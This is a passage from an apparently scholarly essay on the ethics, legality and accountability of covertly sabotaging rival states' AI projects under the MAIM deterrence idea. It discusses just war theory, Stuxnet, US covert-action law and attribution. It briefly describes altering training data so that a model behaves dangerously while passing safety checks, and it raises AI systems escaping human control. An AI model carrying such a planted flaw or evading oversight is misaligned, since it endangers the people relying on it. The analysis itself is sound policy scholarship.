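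The power plant case is uncertain mainly because there is no physical damage. Norway has said that digital sabotage of a power grid could amount to a use of force if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state, but a blackout in one town might fall short of that. *Scenario 03*, a study by CCDCOE, the NATO centre that commissioned the Tallinn Manual, examines a hypothetical attack on a power grid. It finds that the absence of destruction weighs strongly against classifying the operation as an armed attack, but adds that some of the manual's experts would accept severe effects on critical infrastructure as sufficient, even without destruction.

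The hospital complicates this because the Tallinn experts agreed that all reasonably foreseeable consequences count. Their example was people who fall ill after an attack on a water purification plant. State A can foresee that the hospital's emergency generators may fail. If patients died, the operation would almost certainly be a use of force and could be an armed attack, but State A would not know which it had committed until after the power came back.

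Only the attack on the power plant put patients' lives at risk. But if the generators kept working, the law would treat that attack more leniently than the one on the data centre, because only the data centre attack destroyed anything.

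## Whether covert sabotage avoids the moral objections to open force

Most people would judge the attack on the power plant to be worse than the one on the data centre, whatever the law made of them. Moral judgement can also be stricter than the law, because sabotage that breaks no rule may still be wrong. A defender of MAIM could argue that it seldom is:

1. Open force is wrong chiefly because it kills people, destroys property and can start a war.
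2. Covert sabotage kills few people, destroys little and seldom starts a war.
3. Covert sabotage therefore escapes most of the moral objection to open force.

The argument that covert sabotage is less objectionable than open force has some weight. If a government is determined to stop a rival's AI project and must choose between altering its data and firing a missile, it should alter the data. But this comparison supports sabotage only if the government would otherwise have fired the missile. If it would otherwise have kept talking, it has to show that sabotage is better than talking.

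Bloodless attacks can also be wrong. Lucas (2011), a philosopher then at the US Naval Academy, discussed the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia in a talk at Oxford. The attacks, presumably from Russia, followed the Estonian government's removal of a Soviet war memorial from the centre of the capital to a military cemetery. They disrupted online services and caused considerable inconvenience, but Lucas knew of no deaths. He still judged them unjust because moving a statue is no reason to attack a country, the attackers had not seriously tried other means, and the harm fell on civilians.

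The Estonian government made a decision it was entitled to make, and somebody hurt its citizens for it. Whether sabotaging an AI project is wrong for the same reason depends on what the target has done to deserve it, and low casualties do not settle that question.

### The conditions for a just war

Just war theory, which goes back to medieval Christian thinkers such as Thomas Aquinas, sets conditions for starting a war. Dipert (2010), in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, lists six. A state needs a just cause, which has traditionally meant an attack by the enemy. War must be a last resort and have a reasonable chance of success, and its harm must be in proportion to the good it achieves. A proper authority must decide to go to war, and must do so for the sake of the just cause rather than other gain. Under separate rules for the fighting itself, soldiers may aim only at military targets and must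 not do excessive harm to civilians nearby.

Avoiding bloodshed helps State A meet two of these conditions. It makes proportionality much easier to satisfy, and a precise attack may spare civilians altogether. It does not affect whether State B has given State A a just cause, or whether State A is trying to protect itself or to win the race. Nor does it show that sabotage is a last resort. Mazarr has proposed restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops a strategy based on resilience. A government would therefore have to explain why such measures were not enough.

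The chance of success also affects proportionality. Sabotage mostly delays a project, so State A can count only the value of the delay as a benefit. A few months would be very valuable if the two states used them to reach an agreement, but of little value if State B retrained the model under better security.

Dipert, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, doubted that this framework could deal with cyberattacks at all, because it was developed to deal with death and physical damage. He proposed a wider idea of harm, which covers anything that impairs how a system works, whether that system is a person, a machine or an economy. By that standard, altering training data does serious harm even though every machine still runs. Lucas thought that Dipert exaggerated the failure of the old rules, but the wider idea of harm seems right, because a company that loses months of work is harmed even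 if nothing is physically damaged.

Dipert's rules conflict when applied to AI. He held that damage mainly to a country's offensive capability is ethically insubstantial, so it gives the country no good ground for a counterattack. If State B's project is a weapon in development, sabotaging it would do only insubstantial damage by this rule. But Dipert also thought that states in a long, low-level cyber conflict should not interfere with a major power's vital economic and security interests. A leading AI project is such an interest, and the same model may be used to design both drugs and missiles.

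### Whether limited force needs rules of its own

In the preface to the 2006 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American philosopher Michael Walzer suggested a separate ethics for force short of war, such as no-fly zones, single air strikes and CIA operations. He called it *jus ad vim*, the just use of force. Walzer thought it common sense that such measures differ from war, because they lack its "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences", though lawyers may class them as acts of war.

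In *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun turned the suggestion into a set of principles. They wrote mainly about American drone strikes and left cyberattacks to later research, so applying their principles to AI sabotage extends them.

They loosen the demand for a just cause. An attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of citizens would not justify a war, but might justify limited force. But they tighten other conditions. There must be an imminent threat that police work cannot deal with, and the state must first have tried diplomacy. It may aim only to end a specific threat, and must protect civilians more carefully than an army at war, because the provocation is smaller. They would normally expect approval from the UN Security Council, with exceptions for hard cases. They also require that the action not be likely to escalate into war, which just war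 theory does not list as a separate condition.

They come nearest to the problem of AI when they discuss weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that if Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons, and limited force had a good chance of preventing it, a state should try limited force even if failure would lead to war. They do not say what a state may do when the danger is looming but not imminent, or whether it may act alone. MAIM's proponents would have to answer both questions.

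Even on this more permissive account, MAIM's escalation ladder is a problem. Brunstetter and Braun treat limited force as a substitute for war, so the state must ask what is the most it may justly do, not where to begin. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, likewise describes limited force as a self-contained episode rather than a step toward full-scale conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, want early sabotage to show a rival that worse will follow if the rival continues. A defender could answer that the threat of escalation is meant to make escalation unnecessary. It may do so, but the threat works only if State A is prepared to escalate. Its first small attack is therefore part of a plan that includes large ones, and State A must be able to defend the whole plan.

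The philosopher Helen Frowe (2016) argues in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* that a separate theory of limited force is unnecessary, because the ordinary conditions for a just war, properly understood, already determine when such force is permissible. In *Jus ad Vim*, an exchange from the same year (Brunstetter and Frowe, 2016), Brunstetter sees a grey area between law enforcement and war in which the moral rules are unclear. Frowe replies that moral principles cover that area even if the law neglects it. For instance, anyone judging proportionality must already count the danger of escalation among the harms. She also points out that causing less accidental harm does not make a weapon better at meeting the requirement to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because that requirement concerns whom the attacker aims at.

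Frowe's argument is stronger in the case of AI sabotage. If a smaller attack does less harm, it needs less justification, and proportionality can account for that without a new theory. The extra permission in *jus ad vim* would matter most to a state that lacked an ordinary just cause, and that lack should trouble the state. Renic sympathizes with the complaint that the theory permits too much political violence but still values its presumption against escalation. A government could adopt that presumption without accepting a lower standard for using force in the first place.

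### What philosophers made of Stuxnet

Dipert finished his article when researchers had only just identified Stuxnet, and he believed that it had spread around the world while doing little or no damage in Iran. Evidence of broken centrifuges soon contradicted this. His general view has held up better. He wrote that if a preventive attack is ever justified, it will probably be something like a cyberattack, because it can avoid the usual death and destruction.

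Stuxnet did far less harm than Israel's airstrike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, notes that Israeli aircraft dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on the reactor and killed eleven soldiers and civilians. Stuxnet hurt no one and broke only centrifuges, which in Singer's account Iran had obtained illegally.

Whether Stuxnet was also discriminating depends on whether one counts the computers it infected or those it damaged. It spread far beyond Natanz but seldom did damage elsewhere. Its makers also set it to erase itself in 2012 and limited each infected computer to passing it to no more than three others. Singer sees something new in a weapon that infects so many machines and harms so few, and leaves readers to decide which fact matters more. The damage surely matters more than the spread, although the owners of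 the infected computers had not agreed to carry a foreign government's weapon.

Lucas drew general conditions from Stuxnet and other cases. He would permit a cyberattack that aims at military infrastructure and weakens an enemy's ability to carry out highly destructive operations. It must not target or harm civilians, and the attacker must have tried every reasonable alternative, so that further delay would only make things worse. He adapted the last condition from Walzer's defence of striking before an enemy does, and accepted that it would sometimes allow preventive attacks. He thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme could meet these conditions.

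Most AI projects would fail the first of Lucas's conditions. A company that trains a model for sale to the public is not military infrastructure, even if the armed forces are among its customers. A secret government project to build weapons with superintelligence would fit the condition much better. Lucas's conditions therefore support sabotage most clearly against the sort of project that MAIM's proponents fear, and give little support for attacking today's commercial projects.

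The most serious complaint about Stuxnet was that it gave others an example to follow. Langner said in 2011 that it could pass for "a textbook example of a 'just war' approach" because it killed nobody, but he feared that in the long run it had opened Pandora's box. Anyone who found the program could study its design. Lucas was less worried because he thought the weapon had taken a couple of years and hundreds of experts, perhaps thousands, to build, which put it out of reach of terrorists and teenagers.

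That reassurance was reasonable in 2011. It is weaker now that AI models can break into a well-protected test network for a few hundred dollars, though breaking in is only part of what Stuxnet did. A state that uses such a weapon should weigh the harm of teaching others to copy it, which has probably grown as imitation has become easier.

### A danger that may never arrive

Stuxnet caused few casualties, but it is still open to the objection that it was preventive. Moral rules, much like the law, usually allow a state to strike first only when its enemy is about to attack. This limit is well founded because by then the enemy has made its decision, troop movements are evidence of it, and talks have usually failed. A state that acts months or years earlier must guess what its rival will decide, and still has time for other measures.

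Arquilla's *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?* counts preventive war and the preventive use of force among the most "clouded" concepts in military affairs. People commonly associate preventive war with starting a war at the most favourable moment. MAIM partly fits this description even where it stops well short of war. A rival's data centres are easiest to damage before the project has produced anything dangerous, so the best time to attack is also when the attacker knows least about what it is preventing.

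A rule that allowed such attacks would have to allow them to everyone. If State A may sabotage State B because B might one day dominate it, then B may sabotage A for the same reason. Each would also fear a preventive attack by the other, which would give it another reason to strike early. The usual requirement that a threat be imminent prevents this by ruling out attacks on any state that is not preparing to attack anyone.

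A supporter of sabotage can reply that superintelligence is too dangerous for states to wait for certainty, and this reply seems even stronger when the sabotage is mild. Suppose, for illustration, that needless sabotage would do 1 unit of harm to State B, that domination by State B would do 1,000 units of harm to State A, and that sabotage would certainly prevent that domination. On a simple comparison of expected harm, State A should attack whenever the chance of domination is greater than 1 in 1,000.

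If a small chance of enormous harm is enough to justify sabotage, almost any serious AI project is a legitimate target. State B could make the same calculation about State A, and the two would then be justified in sabotaging each other continually. That is a reason to demand a fixed standard of evidence instead of letting each government multiply a small probability by the enormous harm it fears.

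Dipert proposed one in earlier work on pre-emptive attacks. Under it, a state may strike first if waiting would probably bring great damage and if the attack it fears is, judged objectively, more than roughly 90 percent likely. He argued that if every state followed this policy, all would suffer less in the long run, because it would also deter attacks. He judged a government by its evidence, so one that acted on very strong grounds would have acted morally even if it later proved wrong.

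A state acting under MAIM would find it hard to reach 90 percent confidence. State A has to believe that State B will begin an intelligence recursion soon, that the recursion will produce superintelligence before anyone can respond, and that State B will then either use it to dominate others or lose control of it. If State A is 90 percent sure of the first claim, and equally sure of each later claim given the ones before it, it is only about 73 percent sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To be 90 percent sure of all three, it would need to be about 97 percent sure of each. Intelligence agencies might reach that level for the first claim if they had a source inside the project, but nobody can reach it for the other two, on which experts disagree.

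It seems fair to set a lower threshold for altering data than for firing a missile, since a mistake would do less harm. But the threshold must still be high enough to distinguish an exceptional danger from ordinary progress in AI.

Renic, who studies the use of AI in decisions to use force, doubts that an AI system would make the estimate more reliable, because such systems inherit the faults of their data and there may be no useful data for an unprecedented situation. He also warns that officials working with them may come to favour action over inaction. An estimate presented with high confidence could make a weak case for sabotage look strong.

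### How cheap force becomes a habit

A government may turn first to a method that costs little and kills nobody. Lucas called this the great fear about cyberwar. Just war theory relies partly on the horror of war to make leaders hesitate, and that horror is missing when nobody dies.

American drone strikes are the best evidence that this happens. Drones let the United States attack suspected terrorists with less risk to its own forces and, according to their defenders, to civilians. Brunstetter and Braun report a sixfold increase in strikes in Pakistan under President Obama. The programme at first targeted only senior leaders, but officials later approved strikes on unidentified people based on their behaviour. Drones may have helped the United States avoid larger wars, but they also made it easier to use force in places where it would never have sent an army.

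The parallel between US drone strikes in Pakistan and sabotage of AI projects is imperfect. Pakistan was in no position to retaliate, and its government tacitly consented to the strikes. China could respond with sabotage of its own, which would make a cautious government hesitate. However, drone strikes were hard to hide, while altered training data might never be discovered. If the victims think the failure was their own mistake, the attacker faces no consequences and has little reason to stop at one project.

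The pressure may also come from inside the government. Lucas observed that people from the intelligence services, not soldiers, had developed most cyberweapons and the strategies for using them. Soldiers learn the law of armed conflict as part of their profession, while spies have long assumed that it does not apply to them. To their credit, some of the specialists themselves asked whether it was wrong that certain weapons they had to develop seemed to target civilians. Still, an agency that regards tampering as routine intelligence work is unlikely to treat each operation as a last resort.

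Frequent, minor sabotage would be better than occasional bombing if it replaced the bombing. Supporters would need to show that the extra operations prevented worse ones, and the experience with drones suggests that some would not.

### People who depend on the same machines

The claim that covert sabotage does little harm is also weaker for attacks on data centres and their power plants than it was for Stuxnet, because civilians rely on these facilities in a way that nobody relied on the centrifuges at Natanz.

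Dipert remarked that even a massive power failure would not immediately kill many people, except those on life support without backup power. People on life support are the least able to protect themselves. A long failure would also gradually harm others, through unheated homes, spoiled medicines and water pumps that stop working, so an attacker who considered only deaths in the first hour would miss most of the harm.

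Altered training data raises a different problem, because State B may not throw the weak model away. Corrupted data can also make a model behave dangerously while still passing its developers' safety checks. State B might then use the model in a hospital or a power grid, or to help design its successors. One of the main reasons for MAIM is the fear that an AI will escape human control, and careless tampering could make that more likely.

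To reduce this danger, a state would have to be sure that its interference made the model less capable and did nothing else. It could not easily check this because it would not have the finished model to test. The state would also be relying on State B's engineers to notice any dangerous behaviour it had caused, after trying to hide its tampering with the data from them.

### Who is the aggressor

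Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively. They describe the threat of sabotage as an effort to keep some balance of power, and say it can be a proportionate response to a bid for complete power.

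If they are right, State B has given State A a just cause, and many of the earlier objections become much weaker. A state may defend itself before an aggressor attacks, at least when waiting would leave it helpless. But the reply works only if State B is really seeking dominance, State A has very good evidence of this, and State A is not seeking dominance itself.

The first of these is difficult because most of those building advanced AI say they want something else, such as profit or scientific progress. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He is evidently aware of what a lead could bring, but companies and countries have always sought durable advantages over their rivals, and people have not normally called that aggression. It would become aggression if a government meant to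 use the advantage to subdue others.

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that intentions hardly matter, since no state can trust another's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. That may be true, but a state that attacks because of what its rival will be able to do, whatever the rival intends, is engaged in prevention. It cannot also claim to be resisting an aggressor, because aggression is something a government decides to do.

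The danger of losing control gives them a better case, because it does not depend on hostile intentions. They point out that even a state's allies would have reason for grave concern if it began an intelligence recursion. Someone who stores explosives in a block of flats endangers the neighbours without wishing them harm, and the neighbours may intervene. State B could be in that position even if it had broken no law and sincerely believed its precautions were sufficient.

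The neighbours' right to act is limited, though, when the person endangering them has acted in good faith. A fire brigade may pull down an innocent owner's house to keep a fire from spreading, but the fire has to be real and close, and the town ought to compensate the owner. By the same reasoning, State A might be justified in delaying State B's project if a loss of control were near and very likely. It would owe State B an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it could give neither while denying its involvement.

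The most practical test of the self-defence argument may be whether the saboteur is racing too. If State A stops State B's recursion and then carries on with its own, it has removed a competitor rather than kept a balance of power. State B would be right to see the sabotage as part of a bid for dominance, and by Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning would then be entitled to sabotage State A in return.

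State A could show good faith by accepting the limits it imposes on other states. It would have to refrain from an intelligence recursion of its own and let others verify this, for example through the inspections that MAIM's proponents recommend. Its claim to be acting in self-defence would then be far stronger. At present, both the United States and China have companies near the frontier, and talk of winning the race makes such a claim hard to believe from either government.

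Hendrycks and Khoja also expect opinion to move in their favour. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and say that governments will not find it difficult to justify disrupting a rival's project once officials grasp what superintelligence means. They may be right about what people will come to accept, but people have grown used to many practices that were wrong. A government that sabotages a project today has to justify it with reasons available now.

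### States that cannot sabotage anyone

MAIM is mutual only among states that can carry out attacks. The United States and China can threaten each other's projects, and the arrangement is somewhat fair between them because each faces the danger it imposes. A middle-sized country with a promising AI company and a small cyber force faces the threat without being able to make one.

Brunstetter and Braun raise the general problem that limited force with precise weapons lets strong states pursue their own security and interests while leaving weak states at their mercy. In AI, the strong states would also decide where the red line was. They could stop a weaker country's project while tolerating similar projects in each other's countries, where an attack would be more dangerous.

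Weaker countries would still escape domination if the great powers prevented one another from dominating the world, and a delay that prevented a loss of control would protect people everywhere. But that protection would last only as long as it suited the great powers. If the United States and China agreed to develop superintelligence together, weaker countries would have no means of stopping them. Russia's AI industry is weak, but it at least has nuclear weapons to make others listen, while most countries have nothing comparable.

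Sabotage is also hardest to justify against weaker countries, although they are the easiest targets. A weaker country has no veto in the Security Council, so the great powers could bring its project before the Council, as they did with Iran's nuclear programme, and try sanctions and inspections first. State A can argue with some plausibility that nobody else will restrain a superpower, but it can hardly argue this about a country that it could overrule openly.

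Sabotage may harm countries that have no important AI project. If a company from State B builds its largest data centre abroad, State A's attack hits the host country's power grid and perhaps its hospitals. The host has not sought dominance, so the self-defence argument does not justify harming its citizens.

### A minimum that any attack must meet

Even in war, Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids armies to destroy or "render useless" things that civilians need to survive, such as food and drinking-water installations, when the purpose is to deny civilians those things. Dipert criticised this part of the treaty for protecting material objects and neglecting how they function, though the words "render useless" seem to cover a waterworks that a cyberattack has only switched off. The larger gap is that the ban depends on the attacker's purpose. State A wants to stop a data centre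 and accepts that a town will suffer from the loss of electricity, but depriving the town is not its aim.

In the four test cases, the two states are at peace, so State A cannot reasonably claim more freedom than an army at war, and should have less. At a minimum, its attack must not cut off or endanger services that people need to stay alive. It also must not target people, and targeting people has to include striking a place where State A expects people to be killed.

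State A might object that it would not intend those deaths. Many just war thinkers distinguish harm that an attacker intends from harm that it only foresees, and accept some foreseen harm in a war with a just cause. Brunstetter and Braun refuse to extend that allowance to limited force, because the wrong that provokes it is smaller and modern weapons are more predictable. Their stricter view seems right for attacks on AI projects, which may not have been provoked at all.

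To be justified, an attack must meet this minimum, but State A also needs a just cause, strong evidence and no better option.

The attack on the power plant is morally objectionable because State A knew it would endanger the hospital's patients. If the generators keep working, the patients are lucky, and State A deserves no credit. State A's legal responsibility, however, may depend on whether anyone dies. This moral objection would not apply to an attack on a plant that supplied only the data centre.

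The missile strike also fails, because State A fires at a building with people working inside. The engineers and technicians are civilians doing a lawful job, and their skill at it does not make them legitimate targets. A strike on an empty data centre after a clear warning might meet the minimum, but it would still be an open attack on a country at peace, with the danger of war that sabotage is supposed to avoid.

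Wrecking the data centre's cooling could meet the minimum if the building were used only to train State B's model and State A had good reason to expect the staff to be safe. It would not meet the minimum if the same halls also hosted a hospital's records or an emergency service. State A would have to find out beforehand what else the building was used for, and not knowing would be a reason not to proceed. Losing the chips would still seriously harm their owner, who may have done nothing wrong.

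Altering the training data comes closest to being defensible. It leaves the power on, injures nobody directly and delays State B. It meets the minimum as long as the result is only a weak model that State B's engineers discard or keep for harmless work. If the altered data made the model unsafe and State B used it to run something that lives depended on, State A would have put people in danger without being able to see or control the result. State A could protect them by telling State B what it had done, but that would reveal the operation.

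## Secrecy, deniability and who answers for an attack

A saboteur that stays hidden cannot warn the people it has endangered, and nobody can ask it to explain itself. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, the American political scientist Robert Keohane argues that a powerful actor is accountable only if the people it must answer to have information about what it did and some way to penalise it. Secrecy deprives them of that information, and without knowing what happened, they cannot penalise anyone for it.

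Few operations are secret from everyone, however. The United States began bombing Cambodia in 1969 without telling the American public or most of Congress. The people being bombed knew, so the secrecy mainly kept Americans from objecting. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018), a study of covert action, describes the bombing as a signal of resolve to local leaders.

### To whom an attacker might answer

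State A's legislature and public pay for the operation and bear the consequences. If State B discovers that State A altered its training data and retaliates against State A's power grid, voters will suffer for a decision they never heard about. Secrecy prevents them from objecting beforehand and from voting against the responsible politicians afterwards. It also hides failure, so an agency whose tampering achieved nothing can ask for more money to try again.

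State B loses the chance to protest, claim compensation, or take its complaint to the UN Security Council. It also loses the chance to correct State A, which may have mistaken an ordinary commercial model for the start of an intelligence recursion. State B might have been able to prove otherwise if it had known of State A's suspicion.

Injured third parties include the company that owns the chips, its customers, and the patients in the hospital. They need to know whom to sue, but even if they identify the state responsible, it may be immune. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case in which an American citizen accused the Ethiopian government of infecting a home computer in Maryland with spyware. The court held that Ethiopia had immunity as a foreign state because part of the wrong took place abroad. A company whose data centre State A wrecked from a distance could face the same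 obstacle, even if State A confessed.

Other states need to know who did what before they can condemn it, impose sanctions or judge whether they might be next. They also cannot tell whether State A keeps to its own limits. If it promises to sabotage only intelligence recursions but secretly sabotages commercial models too, it will appear to be keeping its promise until someone exposes the sabotage.

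### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for policies of this kind in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In Kant's view, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general principle on which the person acts, is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small one because it divides the larger state's territory. If the large state announced this principle, small states would unite against it and other powers might intervene. The large state therefore has to keep its plan secret, which Kant took as a sign that the plan is unjust.

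The test can condemn a policy but cannot show that it is just. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out, a state too strong for anyone to resist could announce almost any plan, even an unjust one, without spoiling it. The test can also seem to condemn too much. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, but that does not make the raid unjust.

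David Luban, an American philosopher of law, addresses these difficulties in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). Whether a maxim survives publicity depends largely on how broadly it is stated. "We will raid this building on Tuesday" cannot survive publicity, while "the police may plan raids in secret to catch criminals" can. Luban also suggests that a policy's failure under publicity counts against it only if it fails for morally respectable reasons. The mafia has no right to escape the police, so its escape would not be evidence that the raid was unjust. The small states in Kant's example have every right to defend themselves, so a policy's failure because they did so would count against it.

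MAIM does better than most covert action on the general version of the test. Its proponents want rivals to know that an intelligence recursion will lead to sabotage, and the policy works better if everyone has heard of it. A government could publicly debate the red line and the permitted kinds of attack, and keep only particular operations secret.

The individual operation is harder to defend, because announcing it would let State B repair its data. Under Luban's suggestion, we must then ask whether State B would be entitled to protect itself. It would be if its project were an ordinary commercial one, but perhaps not if the project were a bid to dominate other countries. The result of the publicity test therefore depends on whether State A had a just cause, so the test cannot settle whether a particular act of sabotage is just. It is more useful against a government whose real policy differs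 from its announced one. For example, a state that claimed to be preventing a catastrophe while sabotaging rivals to stay ahead could not publish its real policy without losing its excuse.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, because openness might encourage others to do it in worse circumstances. A saboteur could make the same argument for a careful operation that would set a bad example if it became known. But Sidgwick also thought this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret, which would leave outsiders unable to check whether the people relying on it deserved the exception.

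### Covert action and democratic control

The American political philosopher Charles Beitz applies such concerns to the CIA in *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem* (1989). He objects that covert operations are often manipulative and sometimes anonymous, and that American presidents had misused them without having to answer for it. He mainly asks whether any form of accountability can bring this power under control. A Senate committee that investigated the CIA in the 1970s similarly reported a "basic tension—if not incompatibility" between covert operations and constitutional government.

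William Colby, a former director of the CIA, replied in the same volume of the journal. Colby (1989) argued that a democracy must keep some secrets even in peacetime, and that decisions made through the constitutional process are both legal and ethical. In this view, selected legislators can examine operations that the public cannot be told about. Colby would judge the operations by whether they serve self-defence and are proportionate. Beitz complained that Colby's idea of self-defence was "extremely elastic". The same worry applies when Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotaging a rival's AI project as self-defence. If a government may stretch the term in private, a few legislators who hear only its evidence will find it hard to object.

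A different reply is that secrecy gets too much of the blame. Berkowitz and Goodman note in *The Logic of Covert Action* that people would have objected to assassination attempts or support for corrupt dictators even if the United States had acted openly. That is true of the worst cases, and cutting the power to a hospital would be wrong whether or not anyone admitted it. But secrecy also affects which operations take place, because it lets officials approve things they would not defend in public.

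### How American law controls covert action

Early in the Cold War, American officials planned covert action so that the government, or at least the president, could plausibly deny involvement. Congress ended the president's deniability in the 1970s, after inquiries into the CIA. The rules took roughly their present form in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to the contras.

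The 1991 law defines covert action as an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends its role to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. Before the operation begins, the president must sign a finding, a written statement that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first and put the decision in writing within 48 hours, but may not approve an operation after it has happened.

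The president must also report the finding to the intelligence committees of the House and the Senate, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may limit the report to eight congressional leaders. The law also allows for cases in which the president tells nobody in Congress in advance, but the president must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

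These rules are valuable. An agency cannot lawfully begin a covert action on its own, the president cannot later claim ignorance, and investigators can find a written record. Legislators can object in private or refuse to fund an operation. In the mid-1970s Congress cut off money for the CIA's intervention in Angola, though newspapers had already reported on it.

But the committees cannot veto a finding, and their members cannot take a classified objection to the public. They depend largely on the agencies to learn whether a rival is near an intelligence recursion. They may also share the president's wish to stay ahead of China, which would make them poor judges of whether an attack protects the country or just helps its companies. The law forbids a finding that would violate the Constitution or an American statute, but it does not mention international law. Nor does it give the target state,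 injured foreigners or other governments a hearing. At best, it makes the president answer to the first of the four audiences, and only through a few representatives.

Military cyber operations follow separate rules. The 1991 law does not count "traditional military activities" as covert action, and for years officials disagreed about whether a secret cyberattack outside a war could qualify as one of these activities. The defence act for 2019 largely settled the question by classing clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. This includes operations to deter or defend against cyberattacks and operations under a military plan that the president or the defence secretary has approved. Such operations do not need a finding, but the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after the more sensitive ones.

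If the CIA altered State B's training data to weaken its model, the president would have to sign a finding and would normally have to tell the intelligence committees beforehand. If the armed forces did the same thing with the same software, the defence secretary might be able to approve it, and different committees might hear about it two days later. The change to the military's rules had a reasonable purpose, since commanders defending networks may have to act quickly. Sabotage under MAIM would seldom be so urgent. MAIM's proponents expect a recursion to last for months, which leaves time for a president to sign a finding and legislators to question it.

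In *Imposing a Standard*, Gregory Treverton (1989), who served on the staff of the Senate's investigation of the CIA, suggested questions that a president should answer before approving an operation: whether it could survive exposure halfway through, whether it contradicts the country's open policy, what signal others will receive, and what happens if the first attempt fails. Under MAIM, a state whose first attempt fails would move up the escalation ladder, but the question about signals is much harder to answer.

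### What Stuxnet shows about the American rules

Stuxnet predates the 2019 act, and at the time a secret peacetime attack on a nuclear plant would normally have required a finding. If the press reports are right about American involvement, a president probably signed one and some members of Congress probably knew. The public has no official record of either. More than fifteen years after the attack was discovered, neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged it.

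No court has ruled on the damage Stuxnet did at Natanz or on its infection of around 100,000 computers worldwide. The owners of those computers had to find and remove it at their own expense, and no government has offered to compensate them.

The best-known prosecution connected with Stuxnet was that of James Cartwright, a retired general who had been the second-highest officer in the American armed forces. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about discussing the operation with reporters, and President Obama pardoned him three months later.

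The American rules may have worked as intended, and a few legislators may have examined the plan carefully. Outsiders cannot tell, which is a weakness in any system that relies on a few people to represent the public. Voters must trust the overseers without seeing what they approved, and Iran or the owner of an infected computer has no reason to trust them.

### Whether anonymous sabotage can deter

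The law assumes that a government knows whether it wants to hide its part in an attack. MAIM's proponents, however, want both deterrence and covert sabotage, which are hard to combine. Deterrence works best if State B knows who will act and what will provoke them, but covert sabotage works best if State B doubts that anyone has acted at all.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter without attribution. A shipowner may avoid a dangerous strait without knowing which pirates operate there, and a government may likewise decide that a vast AI project is a bad investment because someone will probably ruin it. This is a good answer for the decision to start a project, since State B only has to believe that sabotage is likely.

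Sabotage doesn't send a message if its target mistakes it for an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to communicate "rising discomfort," but engineers who put a failure down to bad luck may run the same project again.

Whether State B blames sabotage for a disappointing training run depends heavily on how common it already believes sabotage to be. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in five disappoints its developers without sabotage, and that sabotage always spoils a run and never leaves a trace. If State B thinks that foreign agents tamper with one run in ten, the chance that they caused a given disappointing result is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent, so the engineers will reasonably suspect themselves first. If State B thinks that foreign agents tamper with half of all runs, the chance rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 percent.

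State B now takes the threat seriously, but it would draw the same conclusion if nobody had touched its project. Widespread fear of anonymous sabotage makes accidental failures look like attacks, so State B may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

A country that has been attacked may blame the wrong state. In February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted computer systems at the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The code contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, soon showed that the attackers had forged one of these clues, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A government retaliating in the first week could easily have chosen the wrong target.

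Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make such deception easier, because an advanced system could copy another country's coding style and habits of communication. They also imagine attacks by groups of AI systems with no clear operator. Using human agents can also hide who is behind an attack. RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes how Russia divides operations, including sabotage, into small tasks for people recruited through encrypted messages, some of whom do not know who they are working for. *Covert Action Reconsidered*, an article published by the CIA, predicts that many more countries will take up covert cyber operations unless victims learn to stop them, which would give victims more suspects to consider.

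Defenders of MAIM could reply that State B can usually guess who attacked it, because few countries could sabotage a leading AI project. In a race between the United States and China, each would immediately suspect the other, and another country could exploit that suspicion. Russia has a weak AI industry and strong cyber forces, so it might gain from damaging an American project and letting China take the blame.

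Anonymity also makes it harder to reward restraint. A threat gives State B a reason to stop only if stopping brings safety. Suppose State B abandons its recursion, as State A demanded, and a third country then ruins its next commercial model. State B cannot tell whether State A broke its word. If this happens more than once, State B may conclude that restraint does not protect it and restart the recursion with better security. The risk of anonymous attacks can discourage a project in general, but it is a poor way to enforce a particular red line.

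### Sponsors who are known and admit nothing

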